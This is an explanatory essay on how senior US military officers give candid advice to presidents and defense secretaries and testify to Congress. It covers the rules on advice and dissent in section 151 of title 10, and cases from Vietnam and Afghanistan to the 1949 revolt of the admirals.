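# Candid Military Advice to Civilian Leaders and Senior Officers' Testimony to Congress

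## Who senior officers answer to

In the United States, elected and appointed civilians make the decisions on war and defense, and the armed forces carry them out. This rule is usually called civilian control of the military. It gives the most senior generals and admirals duties that sometimes conflict. They must tell civilian leaders what they think of a plan, including when they think it is bad. They must then obey any lawful decision, even one they argued against. And if a member of Congress asks what they personally think of that decision, they must answer.

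By the oldest measure, civilian control of the military works in the United States, which has never had a serious coup attempt. Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn, two scholars of civil-military relations, begin with that record in a 2021 article that the National Defense University assigns to senior officers. They add that almost every defense secretary since James Forrestal, the first, has arrived believing that the military gained too much influence under the previous secretary. The worry is that generals will steer decisions that belong to civilians, and advice is one obvious way to do that.

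A hearing on September 28, 2021 shows how awkward this can get. The last American troops had left Afghanistan four weeks earlier, following a decision President Joe Biden announced in April. The official record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021), lists 26 senators as present. The witnesses were Lloyd Austin, the secretary of defense, General Mark Milley, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General Frank McKenzie, who ran US forces in the region as head of Central Command. The senators wanted to know whether the generals had believed in the president's plan. The generals had not, and according to PBS, the military's leaders said they had advised earlier that year that it was not time to withdraw.

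McKenzie tried to answer without revealing his advice to the president. As The Hill's *Overnight Defense & National Security* quoted him, he would not share his recommendation but would give his "honest opinion", and that opinion had "shaped my recommendation". His next sentence began "I recommended that we maintain 2,500 troops". He probably could not have given his opinion and kept his advice private for long, since if the two had differed, he would have had to explain why he advised the president against his own judgment.

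### Two civilian authorities

Senators could put McKenzie in that position because the president is not the only civilian he answers to. The framers of the Constitution divided control of the armed forces between the president and Congress because they distrusted standing armies. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Restrictions on the Position of Secretary of Defense* (2017) traces this distrust to Oliver Cromwell, who used his army to disband the English Parliament in 1653, and to the British troops sent to the colonies without local consent.

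The president, an elected civilian, is commander in chief, which keeps command in one person's hands. The president also commissions officers. Congress declares war, levies the taxes that pay for defense, raises and supports armies, maintains a navy, and makes the rules that govern the forces. The constitutional text, reproduced in Justia's *The War Power*, also bars any appropriation for the army that runs longer than two years, so an army cannot rely for long on money that an earlier Congress voted.

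The Senate also has power over individual officers' careers, as eight former defense secretaries and five former Chairmen explained in an open letter, War on the Rocks' *To Support and Defend* (2022). It must consent to promotions to O-4 (major in the Army, lieutenant commander in the Navy) and above. Congress can also compel officers to testify, with narrow exceptions such as executive privilege, the president's claim to keep some internal deliberations confidential. The signers count the courts as a third authority, because the military must refuse an order that a court rules illegal. But the president and Congress matter most for candor, since judges rarely ask generals for their opinions of war plans.

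Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force major general and military lawyer, complained that the signers never define civilian control. In *Return to Sender?*, Dunlap (2023) points out that officers are subordinate only to civilians who hold legal authority over them, not to every civilian in America. He suggests Article 88 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces, as a working list of those civilians. The article makes it a crime for an officer to use "contemptuous words" against the president, the vice president, Congress, the defense secretary and several other civilian officials and bodies.

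Feaver and Kohn acknowledge that the executive branch still clearly has primacy over Congress, above all in wartime, because it commands the forces, which Congress cannot do, and has the large staffs that plan and run operations. But officers who spend their careers inside the executive branch tend to forget that they also answer to Congress. Most military facilities display a pyramid of photographs with the commander in chief at the top, and Feaver and Kohn would add a picture of the Capitol dome beside him.

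### Who commands and who only advises

Milley outranked every other officer in the armed forces, including McKenzie, but he could not give McKenzie an order on his own authority.

The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the part of federal law that covers the military, sets the chain of command for operations. It runs from the president to the secretary of defense to the combatant commander, unless the president directs otherwise. A combatant commander is the officer in charge of US forces in a region, as McKenzie was, or for a function such as space operations. Combatant commanders write the war plans, organize and employ the forces, and can suspend subordinates and convene courts-martial. They are responsible to the president and the secretary for performing their missions.

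The Joint Chiefs of Staff are an advisory body outside that chain of command. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code* (2023) lists eight members: the Chairman, the Vice Chairman, the top officers of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force, and the chief of the National Guard Bureau. The Chairman is the principal military adviser to the president, the defense secretary, the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, and "may not exercise military command" over the other chiefs or any of the forces. The other members are also advisers, and section 151 of title 10 sets out how their views reach the people they advise.

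The service chiefs, such as the Chief of Staff of the Army, have a second job within their services. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes how the military departments organize, train and equip forces, then provide them to the combatant commands, which conduct operations. A service chief may therefore know better than anyone how worn out the units are but have no say over where they fight.

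The limits on the Chairman's role are less clear in practice than in the text. The president may route communications with the combatant commanders through the Chairman, and the secretary may assign the Chairman to oversee their activities, but neither step confers any power to command. The former secretaries and Chairmen call this being in the "chain of communication". To the commanders, an order the Chairman relays can look much the same as one he gives. At the 2021 hearing, according to a CNN transcript (2021), Senator Roger Wicker confronted Milley with an allegation that he had told combatant commanders to report back to him, and reminded him that they report to the president through the secretary. Whether such an instruction would overstep the Chairman's role depends on what the president and the secretary had authorized.

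Senior officers also deal with civilians outside the chain of command, such as White House staff, Pentagon appointees and officials from other departments. These civilians cannot give the military orders, but they can ask for information if the president or the secretary of defense has given them the task. Feaver and Kohn describe officers bristling at such requests, in effect telling the official that they believe in civilian control but "you are the wrong civilian".

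### The oath and the duty to obey

Officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, not to be loyal to a president. Unlike enlisted members, they do not swear to obey orders, and students in the National Defense University course are asked to think about this omission. It raises the question of whether an oath to the Constitution alone can override an order that an officer considers unwise.

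Dunlap thinks that people make too much of the oath. The Constitution that officers swear to support also makes the president commander in chief, and everyone in uniform owes the president's lawful orders "instant obedience". Every officer also holds a commission from the president, which requires the officer to "observe and follow such orders and directions" as the president may give. The oath does not license officers to enforce their own readings of the Constitution. Dunlap favors the law professor Orin Kerr's narrower interpretation, that the oath is roughly a promise to stay loyal to constitutional government and to support no rebellion against it.

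An officer must refuse an illegal order but obey a lawful one, even if it is foolish. The former secretaries and Chairmen agree that civilians have "the right to be wrong" and that officers must carry out legal orders whose wisdom they doubt. Feaver and Kohn explain that civilians hold authority because voters chose them and can remove them, not because they know more about war, and that punishing an unwise decision is the voters' job.

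Orders that are legal but immoral are a harder case. Several Chairmen have said or written that the duty to disobey covers them. Feaver and Kohn, following Dunlap, call this a myth because the military code has no exception for immoral orders, and an officer who refuses a lawful order on grounds of conscience can be punished. They worry that because moral standards vary from one officer to the next, a general who enforces a personal standard takes over a choice that belongs to someone else. This is a strong argument about who decides, but it is much less comfort to the officer who has to carry out the order, and scholars still disagree about what that officer should do.

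Officers have a duty to obey the president, who can also remove the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff without cause. The Chairman's term is four years, but the Chairman serves "at the pleasure of the President". Congress has slower means of control. Senators can refuse an officer's next promotion, and both houses can refuse to fund a program.

### Four acts

Arguments about military candor often go wrong because people treat different acts as one. A general who thinks a plan will fail may, without changing that opinion, advise against it before the president decides, carry it out afterward, answer a legislator who asks about it, or campaign against it.

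Officers give advice in private, before the decision. Feaver and Kohn call this "speaking up" and regard it as an obligation, because civilian leaders need to hear the contrary view while they can still use it. They add two conditions that officers like less. An adviser may not hide or omit options to push the president toward a favorite. An adviser must also recognize when the case has been heard, because pressing it further does damage of its own.

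Senior officers must carry out the president's decision fully, faithfully and without deliberate delay, even if the president never consulted the military, provided the order is legal.

Officers usually answer legislators' questions in public, after they have advised the president. Before the Senate confirms them, top officers promise under oath to give Congress their personal professional opinion if asked. Congress can require them to give that opinion, but it cannot force them to reveal what they told the president in confidence. Milley kept to this distinction in 2021 when Senator Tom Cotton asked whether he had presented his assessment to Biden in person. As quoted by The Post Millennial, Milley declined to discuss his Oval Office conversations, then said "I can tell you what my personal opinion was". Since the fall of 2020, he had favored keeping 2,500 troops, perhaps rising to 3,500,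 while working toward a negotiated settlement. Cotton also asked why he had not resigned. Milley replied that resigning in protest is a "political act", The Independent reported, and that he intended to carry out legal orders.

Campaigning, which Feaver and Kohn call "speaking out," means taking a disagreement to the press, or to influential people with access to the press, to push the president toward the military's preference. An officer can campaign before or after a decision. The audience, the timing, the aim and who started the conversation all help distinguish campaigning from honest testimony, but none is a conclusive test. Feaver and Kohn warn that testimony comes close to insubordination when an officer uses it to champion the military's view over a decision civilians have made or are still weighing. A general who quietly arranges for a friendly senator to ask the right question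 is both answering a legislator and campaigning.

### Why a second authority makes candor harder

If the president were the only civilian in charge of the military, a general with doubts would state them in private, hear the decision and carry it out. The president might resent the advice, but nobody outside the room would have a right to hear it.

Congress has a right to the general's opinion, but it tends to ask at the worst time for the president, in public and on the record, after the decision has been made and the results are coming in. Some of those asking want the president to fail. The day after the 2021 hearing, Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell (2021), in *Top Generals Contradict President Biden's Claims on Afghanistan*, told the Senate that the Democratic president's account of his decision did not match "the sworn testimony of his top military advisors". The complaint had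 a basis, since the generals' answers conflicted with what Biden had told ABC in August, as Good Morning America noted. Milley and McKenzie had only answered questions, but the effect for the White House was much the same as if they had campaigned against Biden. Austin, who stood between McKenzie and the president in the chain of command, also testified at the hearing.

An officer can reduce that harm by saying less, but this leaves the other authority with less information. On July 21, 2026, during the war with Iran, General Dan Caine, by then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, appeared before the Senate Appropriations Committee with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Republicans were pushing a $95 billion package to fund the military and other priorities, and 17 Americans had died in the war, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Hegseth is facing questions from senators over funding for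 the Iran war* (2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked Caine whether Iran would charge tolls in the Strait of Hormuz if the United States ended its blockade and went home. Caine called the question a hypothetical, and Kennedy replied that he appreciated the general's discretion but needed "some straight talk", according to Leeman's Mediaite story *'We Need Straight Answers!' GOP Senator Scolds Hegseth for Iran Answers* (2026).

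On August 8, ynet's *Trump's top general seeks Iran war 'off-ramp' as US military options narrow* (2026) reported that Caine had privately warned senior advisers to President Donald Trump that airpower alone was unlikely to achieve the president's goals. Gulf News' *US General Caine warns Trump advisers airpower won't defeat Iran* (2026) attributed the account to CNN, which cited unnamed sources. CNN's account appeared more than two weeks after the hearing, and Kennedy had asked about tolls rather than airpower, so it does not prove that Caine held anything back in July. If the account is right, Caine was doing what an adviser should. Somebody then made the advice public, and a president reading the news cannot easily tell whether the general was responsible.

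But an officer who answered only to the president would have no lawful place to take advice the president had rejected. Congress provides one, and Feaver and Kohn describe it as the constitutional path for registering concerns about a policy. Without it, the public might have heard only Biden's version of the military advice on Afghanistan. Feaver and Kohn also think that politically deft officers have learned over several generations to play the president and Congress off against each other, and that this has made military policy worse.

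## How military advice reaches the president and the defense secretary

The Joint Chiefs often disagree, and the Chairman is the only one of them who is by law a standing adviser to the National Security Council, where the president and cabinet members discuss foreign and defense policy. Congress has therefore written rules, in section 151 of title 10, about whose views he must present. The U.S. Code's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2023) gives the wording, with a note on each amendment.

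### The rules in section 151

Subsection (b) makes the Chairman the principal military adviser, a role the Joint Chiefs held as a body until 1986. The other members are still advisers, but only "as specified in subsection (d)".

Subsection (c) requires the Chairman to consult the other members of the Joint Chiefs and the combatant commanders "as necessary". When he advises the president or the secretary, he must also tell them about the range of military opinion, but only "as he considers appropriate". He can therefore leave out a commander's objection that he thinks is eccentric and still comply.

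The Chairman loses that discretion when another member of the Joint Chiefs gives him an opinion that disagrees with his advice or adds to it. Under subsection (d), he must present that opinion at the same time as his own advice. The member does not have to put it in writing, although a written opinion is harder to misstate. The Chairman must also set up procedures to keep other members' opinions from unduly delaying his advice.

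Combatant commanders are not members of the Joint Chiefs, so they cannot use this route. Their communications with the president or secretary go through the Chairman unless either directs otherwise, as General Dan Caine explained in 2025 in his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General John Daniel Caine*. Caine promised to pass on the commanders' advice along with his own.

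The weak point in this process is that the Chairman presents the other chiefs' advice. Maxwell Taylor, the Chairman during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, would give President John F. Kennedy the chiefs' position, then offer a "personal view" that differed considerably, and then criticize theirs. James Golby, an Army officer, and Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official, describe this in *Why "Best Military Advice" is Bad for the Military* (2018) and add that a 2012 instruction now requires the Chairman to present the commanders' views and any divergent views of other chiefs. But a Chairman could follow both the instruction and the statute and still do much of what Taylor did.

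Congress rewrote parts of section 151 in December 2016. The House Armed Services Committee wanted to improve strategic planning while keeping the Chairman as the "principal, independent" military adviser, according to its report, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2017). The changes strengthened the Chairman's duty to consult, which had previously applied only "as he considers appropriate". They also allowed the chiefs, alone or as a group, to advise the president directly after informing the Chairman and the secretary, without needing permission from either.

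At the same time, Congress repealed subsection (e). In the U.S. Code (1995), that subsection said members of the Joint Chiefs "shall provide advice" on a particular matter when the president, the National Security Council or the secretary asks for it. The U.S. Code (2011) extended this duty to requests from the Homeland Security Council.

The chiefs gained permission to volunteer advice but lost the statutory duty to answer. The repeal probably matters least when the president asks, because a president can order a chief to give an opinion. It may matter more to a chief whose secretary would prefer silence. Before 2016, that chief could reply that the law required an answer. Now the law only permits one, and the chief has to warn the secretary first. Read literally, the law requires this warning even if the president telephones with a question, though a chief seems unlikely to delay answering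 the president to give it.

The 2016 law also gave each Chairman appointed from 2019 onward a four-year term instead of a two-year term that the president could renew. A Chairman no longer needs reappointment after two years, which removes one reason to soften advice, although the president can still dismiss him at any time.

These routes for advice remain open. According to a later edition of the U.S. Code, a December 2025 law added subsection (h) to the section. PolicyRisk's summary of the amended section still lists the provisions on advice and disagreement, along with the chiefs' separate right to make recommendations to Congress.

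### From a command's planners to the president

Most military advice starts well below the Joint Chiefs. Suppose a government in the Middle East is losing a civil war, and the president wants to know what US forces could do about it. *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes 2016), a Council on Foreign Relations paper that draws on interviews with former officials, describes how the answer would reach the president.

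The secretary sends a directive to the Joint Staff, the officers who work for the Chairman. They refine it and pass it to Central Command, whose planners do most of the analysis, including how many troops the job needs, how to move and supply them, and what could go wrong. Under military doctrine, planners should develop several courses of action, but developing one in detail takes weeks. Planners short of time often develop the course they prefer and add a "high" and a "low" version in much less detail. Other ideas can be lost at this stage, before anyone in Washington has seen them and without anybody meaning to hide them.

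The commander's recommendation goes back to the Joint Staff, which checks it against the forces available worldwide. Central Command cannot do this itself because its planners do not know what forces Korea or Europe might need, and they tend to assume that their own request will come first. The Chairman may then reach a different view from the commander. A service chief who disagrees with the Chairman can submit a dissenting opinion under subsection (d).

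Civilians in the secretary's office then review the plan, which can add months. Janine Davidson, lead author of the Council on Foreign Relations paper, once held the first senior civilian post in that review chain. According to Golby and Karlin, she often received a single option for the secretary to consider.

The secretary's office and the Joint Staff then try to agree before they face the White House. A former senior Pentagon official told Davidson and colleagues that the two have two votes if they agree but cancel each other out if they disagree. In an insider's account published by National Defense University Press in 2020, the secretary and the Chairman also typically arrive with a single position. Agreeing beforehand is a sensible tactic for the Pentagon, but the secretary and the Chairman may have already settled a disagreement that the president needs to hear about.

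At the White House, committees of officials from several departments review the plan. Assistant secretaries meet first, then deputies, then department heads, and finally the National Security Council meets with the president. The officers at the early meetings often cannot contribute much. Golby, who had worked on the Joint Staff, wrote in The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) that officers often said a paper was on its way but they could not comment because the Chairman or the secretary had not yet given feedback. Many papers arrived only at the deputies' meeting or later, which left the diplomats little time to adapt their own plans to them. Just before Golby's first such meeting, a fellow officer warned him that "these civilians just don't understand the military". During the meeting, the civilians asked her reasonable questions for nearly ninety minutes,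 and she did not answer them.

Presidents sometimes skip most of these steps. In his second term, George W. Bush held regular video conferences with the head of Central Command about the war in Iraq. A direct call bypasses several filters, but the president then hears one regional commander's view without the Joint Staff's knowledge of what else the forces might have to do. Bush's conferences also left other members of the National Security Council uninformed.

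In other cases the request never reaches the planners. A former senior official told Davidson and colleagues that Bush agonized over whether to intervene in Darfur, in western Sudan, to stop a genocide. His military advisers would not discuss options without a formal request. White House officials never made one because they assumed it would leak at once.

War on the Rocks' *Towards a Concept of Good Civilian Guidance* recounts that the director of the Joint Staff told a group of defense fellows in 2015, "We want objectives, they want options." Both requests are reasonable, because planners cannot work out how many troops a mission needs without knowing its purpose, and a president cannot sensibly choose a goal without knowing what it would require.

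Planning for Syria repeated this cycle for two years. The Pentagon began planning in March 2011, but the White House never formally stated that it intended to intervene, and it kept asking for new options as the war made the old ones useless. Twenty-five months in, General Martin Dempsey, then Chairman, sent the head of the Senate Armed Services Committee a short public letter setting out five options with the costs and risks of each. Davidson and colleagues regard the letter as the kind of document many civilians had been waiting for, though none of the options looked attractive.

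Military planners produce more material than a president has time to read, so someone has to cut it down. This becomes a problem when officers drop a feasible option because they dislike it. Feaver and Kohn think presidents have a right to see workable options that fit their goals, if only to learn how difficult those options would be.

### What "best military advice" means

Senior officers often describe what they owe civilians as "best military advice". The phrase comes from neither statute nor doctrine. Golby and Karlin found that the Goldwater-Nichols Act, the 1986 law that created the modern section 151, does not require advice to be "best" and specifies only three times that it should be "military".

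People disagree about what military advice covers. Martin Dempsey, a former Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used to say that his job was to help civilians understand what they could do, and that deciding what they should do was up to them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Colin Powell, then Chairman, asked at a National Security Council meeting whether liberating Kuwait was worth a war. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told him to "stick to military matters", and Powell accepted that he had overstepped.

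Senator John McCain took a much broader view in 2017, at the hearing on General Joseph Dunford's reappointment as Chairman. He took "best military advice" to mean the best advice *from* the military, including advice on national security policy and strategy. In his view, officers had a duty to tell civilians what they thought was right, and civilians could disregard it. President Kennedy had wanted both narrow military advice and broader help. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, his talking points for the Joint Chiefs asked for the military factor "clear and unfiltered". But he also called the chiefs "more than military men" and expected them to help fit military requirements into the wider situation.

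Golby and Karlin want officers to stop using the phrase, and they have five objections to it.

One problem with the phrase "best military advice" is that "best" makes military advice sound superior to civilian advice. Officers do not talk about their "best military exercises", and no civilian department has a matching phrase. Intelligence agencies attach a confidence level to their assessments, but officers have no such system, so any advice can be called "best". The word may only mean that the Chairman's advice ranks above that of other officers, but Congress gave competing military advice a path to the president and left civilians to decide which is best. Feaver and Kohn ask who was giving the best military advice in 2006, when some distinguished officers advised Bush to send more troops to Iraq and others advised against it.

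Golby and Karlin also think the phrase turns a recommendation into an ultimatum. If a president rejects the "best" advice and it leaks, critics can easily turn the rejection into a headline. This gives presidents a reason to court generals or hide behind them. The Niskanen Center, in its review of the article, cited Trump's ban on transgender troops as an example. Golby's research with Feaver and Kyle Dropp found that public military advice can shape opinion about the use of force, especially when military leaders are united. But Golby and Karlin concede that no research shows that the word "best" has an effect of its own.

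They also object to the word "military" in "best military advice". The phrase suggests that officers can separate military questions from political ones, but a military operation makes sense only in relation to a political goal, and that goal may change as the costs become clear. They cite General David Goldfein, the Air Force chief of staff, who said in 2017 that he had an obligation to give best military advice and that civilian leaders had no responsibility to take it. They agree with Goldfein about who decides, but they think officers and civilian leaders should keep talking after the advice is given.

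The fourth objection is that "best" implies a single answer when civilians need several options. Peter Rodman, an assistant secretary of defense under Bush, used to ask for something between "doing nothing and thermonuclear war". When the whole leadership endorses one answer, civilians also tend not to hear the views of officers who disagree.

Finally, Golby and Karlin argue that the phrase "best military advice" does not reflect how bureaucracies make policy. Decisions come from many meetings and much bargaining, mostly among staff, and officers take part at nearly every level. An officer who delivers best military advice and then withdraws seems to be disclaiming responsibility for the result, or wanting to be on the record in case it goes wrong. The intended audience is also unclear, since the same advice cannot be both a private memo to the president and a public strategy document.

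The case for the phrase "best military advice" rests on its most ordinary meaning. Sholtis (2019) reports that many military leaders and civilian observers see it as an expression of civilian control, in which generals advise and presidents and secretaries decide. Feaver and Kohn write that, on the most charitable reading, it means professional judgment backed by good staff work rather than what the boss wants to hear. Senators also use it to mean candid advice. In 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Caine whether he would give the president his best military advice even when it differed from the president's own views, and he answered, "I will." Used this way, the phrase gives officers a respectable name for unwelcome advice.

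General James Cartwright, a retired Marine and former Vice Chairman, used the phrase as the title of a commentary in Strategic Studies Quarterly (2015). Without defending the wording, he took it as the usual name for officers' professional judgment, which he described as part process, part knowledge and skill, and "a healthy dose of art". Most of the commentary is about the mistakes officers make in giving this advice. They settle on one course too early and make every alternative look inadequate, which "boxes in" the civilians. Their plans leave no room for what diplomats and other agencies might do. The services and commands push for their own priorities, so civilians struggle to get the military to fight the war it is in. Cartwright also wanted officers with doubts about risk or resources to raise them early, while the system can still respond. He did not accept losing the argument as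 grounds, by itself, for dissent.

Cartwright and Golby and Karlin therefore want much the same behavior. They don't settle whether the phrase "best military advice" causes the bad habits, and there is little evidence that it does. Golby and Karlin choose Dempsey's letter on Syria as an ideal example of military advice, even though Dempsey told the senator in it that he deserved "my best military advice". The letter's five options, each with a cost estimate, helped the reader more than the phrase could have hurt. Still, if civilians hear the phrase as a threat, as Feaver and Kohn report, an officer gives up very little by dropping the word "best".

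### The Joint Chiefs and Vietnam, 1964–65

Vietnam is the standard example of senior officers saying too little. The trouble began under Kennedy, who distrusted the chiefs after they endorsed the Bay of Pigs plan. He relied on Taylor, first as a White House aide and then as Chairman, while Defense Secretary Robert McNamara took tight control of the Pentagon. Davidson and colleagues think the top generals learned from this to be more political. As the war got worse, many kept quiet to build influence for later. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson told the assembled chiefs, "You're my team now; you're all Johnson men," and none of them corrected him.

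The best-known account is *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) by H. R. McMaster, an Army officer and historian who later became Trump's national security adviser. McMaster put much of the blame on Johnson and McNamara. Johnson wanted to win the 1964 election and protect his domestic program, so he avoided an open debate about the war, and McNamara offered him a policy of gradual pressure on North Vietnam. The chiefs doubted that gradual pressure would work, but each service had its own idea of what to do instead, and Taylor played down their objections in his reports to the president. In McMaster's telling, the chiefs went along with a series of small steps that they expected to fail, hoping Johnson would later approve the larger war they thought necessary. They also let Congress and the public believe that the commitment would be smaller than the chiefs themselves expected.

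Many officers concluded from McMaster's book that the chiefs should have confronted President Johnson and, if he ignored them, resigned. Golby, writing in Strategic Studies Quarterly, calls this a "misguided reading", and Feaver and Kohn agree that it misreads McMaster. Like McMaster, they think the chiefs owed Johnson candid advice. But an officer who takes the wrong lesson from the book may start to insist on a policy when the job is to advise on it.

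It is unclear whether candor would have changed anything. President Johnson knew that the generals wanted a bigger war, and he complained that they had no idea of strategy beyond "more men!" In March 1965 the Army chief of staff, Harold K. Johnson, reportedly told him that winning might take 500,000 troops and five years. Dissent alone also does not seem to determine how well a decision turns out. In Strategic Studies Quarterly, Feaver writes that officers had plenty of chances to dissent before Bush sent more troops to Iraq and before President Barack Obama's decisions on Syria and Iraq, and that some of those decisions turned out better than others.

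Johnson knew that his generals wanted more troops, but he seldom heard the chiefs explain to him in person, as a group, why they expected his chosen course to fail. The modern subsection (d) would have required Taylor to present a colleague's objection, but only if the colleague had been willing to submit one.

### The Afghanistan review of 2009

Obama spent the fall of 2009 deciding how many more troops to send to Afghanistan, and he came to believe that the military was steering him toward one number.

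General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, offered three options. According to Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), the smallest was about 10,000 to 11,000 additional troops, mainly to train Afghan forces, and the others were 40,000 and 85,000. The military could hardly have found 85,000 troops, and the smallest option meant giving up most of the strategy McChrystal was recommending, which left 40,000. "I have one option that was framed as three options," Obama complained, in a remark Golby and Karlin quote from Woodward. "I want three real options to choose from." Golby and Karlin also quote a *New York Times* report in which some people in uniform agreed, saying the framing made a smaller number look like "a path to certain defeat".

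By November the list had grown to four options. Those for 85,000 and 40,000 troops remained, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates had proposed 30,000 to 35,000. Vice President Joe Biden favored a "hybrid" plan for 20,000, which Cartwright, then Vice Chairman, had helped write. On December 1 Obama announced that he would send 30,000.

McChrystal's staff could have produced the first list without trying to trap anyone, because planning done in a hurry tends to yield a favored plan with a larger and a smaller variant. The 20,000-troop plan is harder to explain this way. By Woodward's account, Admiral Mike Mullen, the Chairman, did not want it to go to the White House. If that is right, a senior officer tried to withhold from the president an option that the vice president had requested, which is much worse than presenting three options badly. Golby wrote in The Strategy Bridge that claims of withheld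 options affected relations between civilians and the military for years. McChrystal's public remarks in London during the review also strained those relations.

*The Process Is Working* (2021), a reply to critics who think the military has grown too powerful, treats the dispute as a split between the Defense Department and the White House, with civilians on both sides. This view has some support, since Gates was a civilian, and Golby and Karlin describe him and Mullen as opposed to McChrystal at first. But it does not answer Obama's complaint, because a president who gets one realistic option has the same problem whether or not a civilian secretary helped the generals narrow the list.

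The mistrust on both sides outlasted the main decision. After the White House and the Pentagon had agreed on a total, the Pentagon asked for another 4,500 "enablers", the support troops who keep combat units supplied and moving. Military planners consider these a normal part of any long deployment, but to the White House the number seemed to be creeping up again. "I'm done with this!" Obama said, according to Woodward's account, which Davidson and colleagues cite, and his deputy national security adviser doubted that the extra troops were necessary. The second-guessing infuriated Gates, and Davidson and colleagues report that he came closer to resigning that day than on any other day as secretary.

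## The Joint Chiefs' legal right to make recommendations to Congress

Section 151(f) of title 10 of the U.S. Code allows a member of the Joint Chiefs, after "first informing the Secretary of Defense", to make any recommendation to Congress about the Defense Department that the member thinks appropriate. A service chief who loses an argument inside the Pentagon may therefore take it to Congress without waiting to be asked.

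The law requires a chief to inform the secretary but not to get permission. It sets no notice period, so a chief could probably comply by calling the secretary on the morning of a visit to the Capitol. The secretary can use the time available to try to dissuade the chief or to prepare a reply. An order to keep quiet would be hard to defend, because Congress could have required the secretary's consent but did not.

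Only the eight members of the Joint Chiefs have this right. It does not extend to combatant commanders, although they run the wars, or to the officers who work for the chiefs. The provision also does not prevent a president from removing a chief who exercises the right.

A chief has to inform fewer people before making recommendations to Congress than before volunteering advice to the president, which also requires telling the Chairman.

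Section 151(f) also makes it harder to say when an officer is campaigning. Approaching a legislator unprompted is usually a reason for suspicion, but section 151(f) lets a member of the Joint Chiefs do so after telling the secretary of defense. Congress also has its own authority over the armed forces. Answers to a senator's questions rest on a separate promise that nominees make at confirmation. Section 151(f) doesn't cover a chief who gives the same opinion to a reporter.

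### The revolt of the admirals

Congress created the right in the 1949 amendments to the National Security Act, which President Harry Truman signed on August 10, 1949. The original 1947 act had placed the Army, Navy and Air Force under a secretary of defense with few powers. The amendments made the three service departments subordinate parts of a new Department of Defense. Eisenhower (1958) later recounted in *Special Message to the Congress on Reorganization of the Defense Establishment* that the defense secretary alone then represented them in the cabinet and the National Security Council. The services had lost their separate representation in both bodies, and the new clause let their civilian secretaries and the Joint Chiefs take a case to Congress instead.

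Two months later, the Navy's top officer publicly contradicted the defense secretary before a House committee and lost his job. The dispute behind his testimony dated from World War II. According to *The Revolt of the Admirals*, an account by the Navy's own Naval History and Heritage Command, air leaders believed that strategic bombing had won the war and that one service should control air power. The Navy believed the Pacific campaigns had proved the value of aircraft carriers. At a conference in Key West in March 1948, the services agreed that the Navy would keep its aircraft and the Air Force would have sole charge of strategic bombing.

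The Navy also wanted a new carrier, the *United States*, large enough to launch planes carrying atomic bombs. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the chief of naval operations, told Congress in May 1948 that the Joint Chiefs had agreed to it. The Air Force denied this. The chiefs then reconsidered the question and approved the carrier over the Air Force's objection, and Congress funded it.

Louis Johnson became defense secretary in March 1949 and reopened the matter. This time the Army sided with the Air Force. On April 23, five days after the shipyard laid the keel, Johnson canceled the carrier with Truman's tacit approval. He had not consulted Denfeld or Navy Secretary John Sullivan, who resigned in fury. Francis Matthews, a lawyer and businessman with no federal government experience, replaced Sullivan.

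The carrier had been competing for money with the B-36, the Air Force's long-range bomber. Cedric Worth, a civilian aide to the Navy's undersecretary, wrote an anonymous paper alleging that Johnson and the Air Force secretary had pushed the bomber for corrupt reasons. Worth gave copies to an aircraft manufacturer and to members of Congress. A congressman who opposed the B-36 based a speech on the paper, and the House Armed Services Committee, under Carl Vinson, had to investigate. The hearings opened on August 9, the day before Truman signed the amendments. They produced no evidence of kickbacks, and at the end of the month Worth admitted writing the paper.

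Navy officers then made things worse for themselves. Captain John Crommelin, a well-known naval aviator, held two unauthorized press conferences attacking the unification of the services, and Matthews suspended him. An admiral leaked a false story to *The Washington Post* that Matthews had forbidden Navy leaders to testify against the bomber. Investigators looking for the source of the leak raided the Navy office that had prepared much of the case against unification. To the public, these events looked like one organized effort to undermine the civilians in charge.

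The committee began a second round of hearings on October 6 and heard 36 witnesses by October 21, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Some naval officers in the room laughed at Matthews' testimony. Matthews had tried to keep Admiral Arthur Radford, a leading naval aviator, from testifying in open session because his testimony might "give aid & comfort to a potential enemy". Time's *Revolt of the Admirals* reported that the committee overruled him. Vinson asked Radford whether the Navy officially endorsed his views. Radford said no, but claimed that every senior officer shared them on the main issue, and began naming those officers, including Denfeld. Time reported that Vinson cut him off, saying "Now, that's sufficient".

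Denfeld testified on October 13, as the Navy's last witness. Against the wishes of Matthews and Johnson, he defended the Navy's role in war and criticized both the budget cuts and the loss of the carrier. General Omar Bradley, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, responded in his own testimony by accusing the Navy's leaders of subverting civilian control. On October 27, at the request of Matthews and Johnson, Truman agreed to transfer Denfeld out of his post.

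Denfeld had not strictly used the new clause, since he testified at a hearing the committee had called, but the committee still defended him under it. Its March 1950 report found no merit in the Navy's accusations, and The Strategy Bridge's *I Am the Monarch of the Sea* (2018) treats that finding as the end of the affair. But the report also criticized Johnson for the summary way he had canceled the carrier, and it condemned Denfeld's removal as a reprisal for his testimony. The committee thought the removal would discourage other officers from testifying honestly. It also held that the removal violated the 1949 law, because Congress had written the clause to prevent this kind of punishment.

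That reading is generous to Denfeld, who did not get his job back. The clause protected a chief's freedom to make recommendations but included nothing about what a president could do to the chief afterward.

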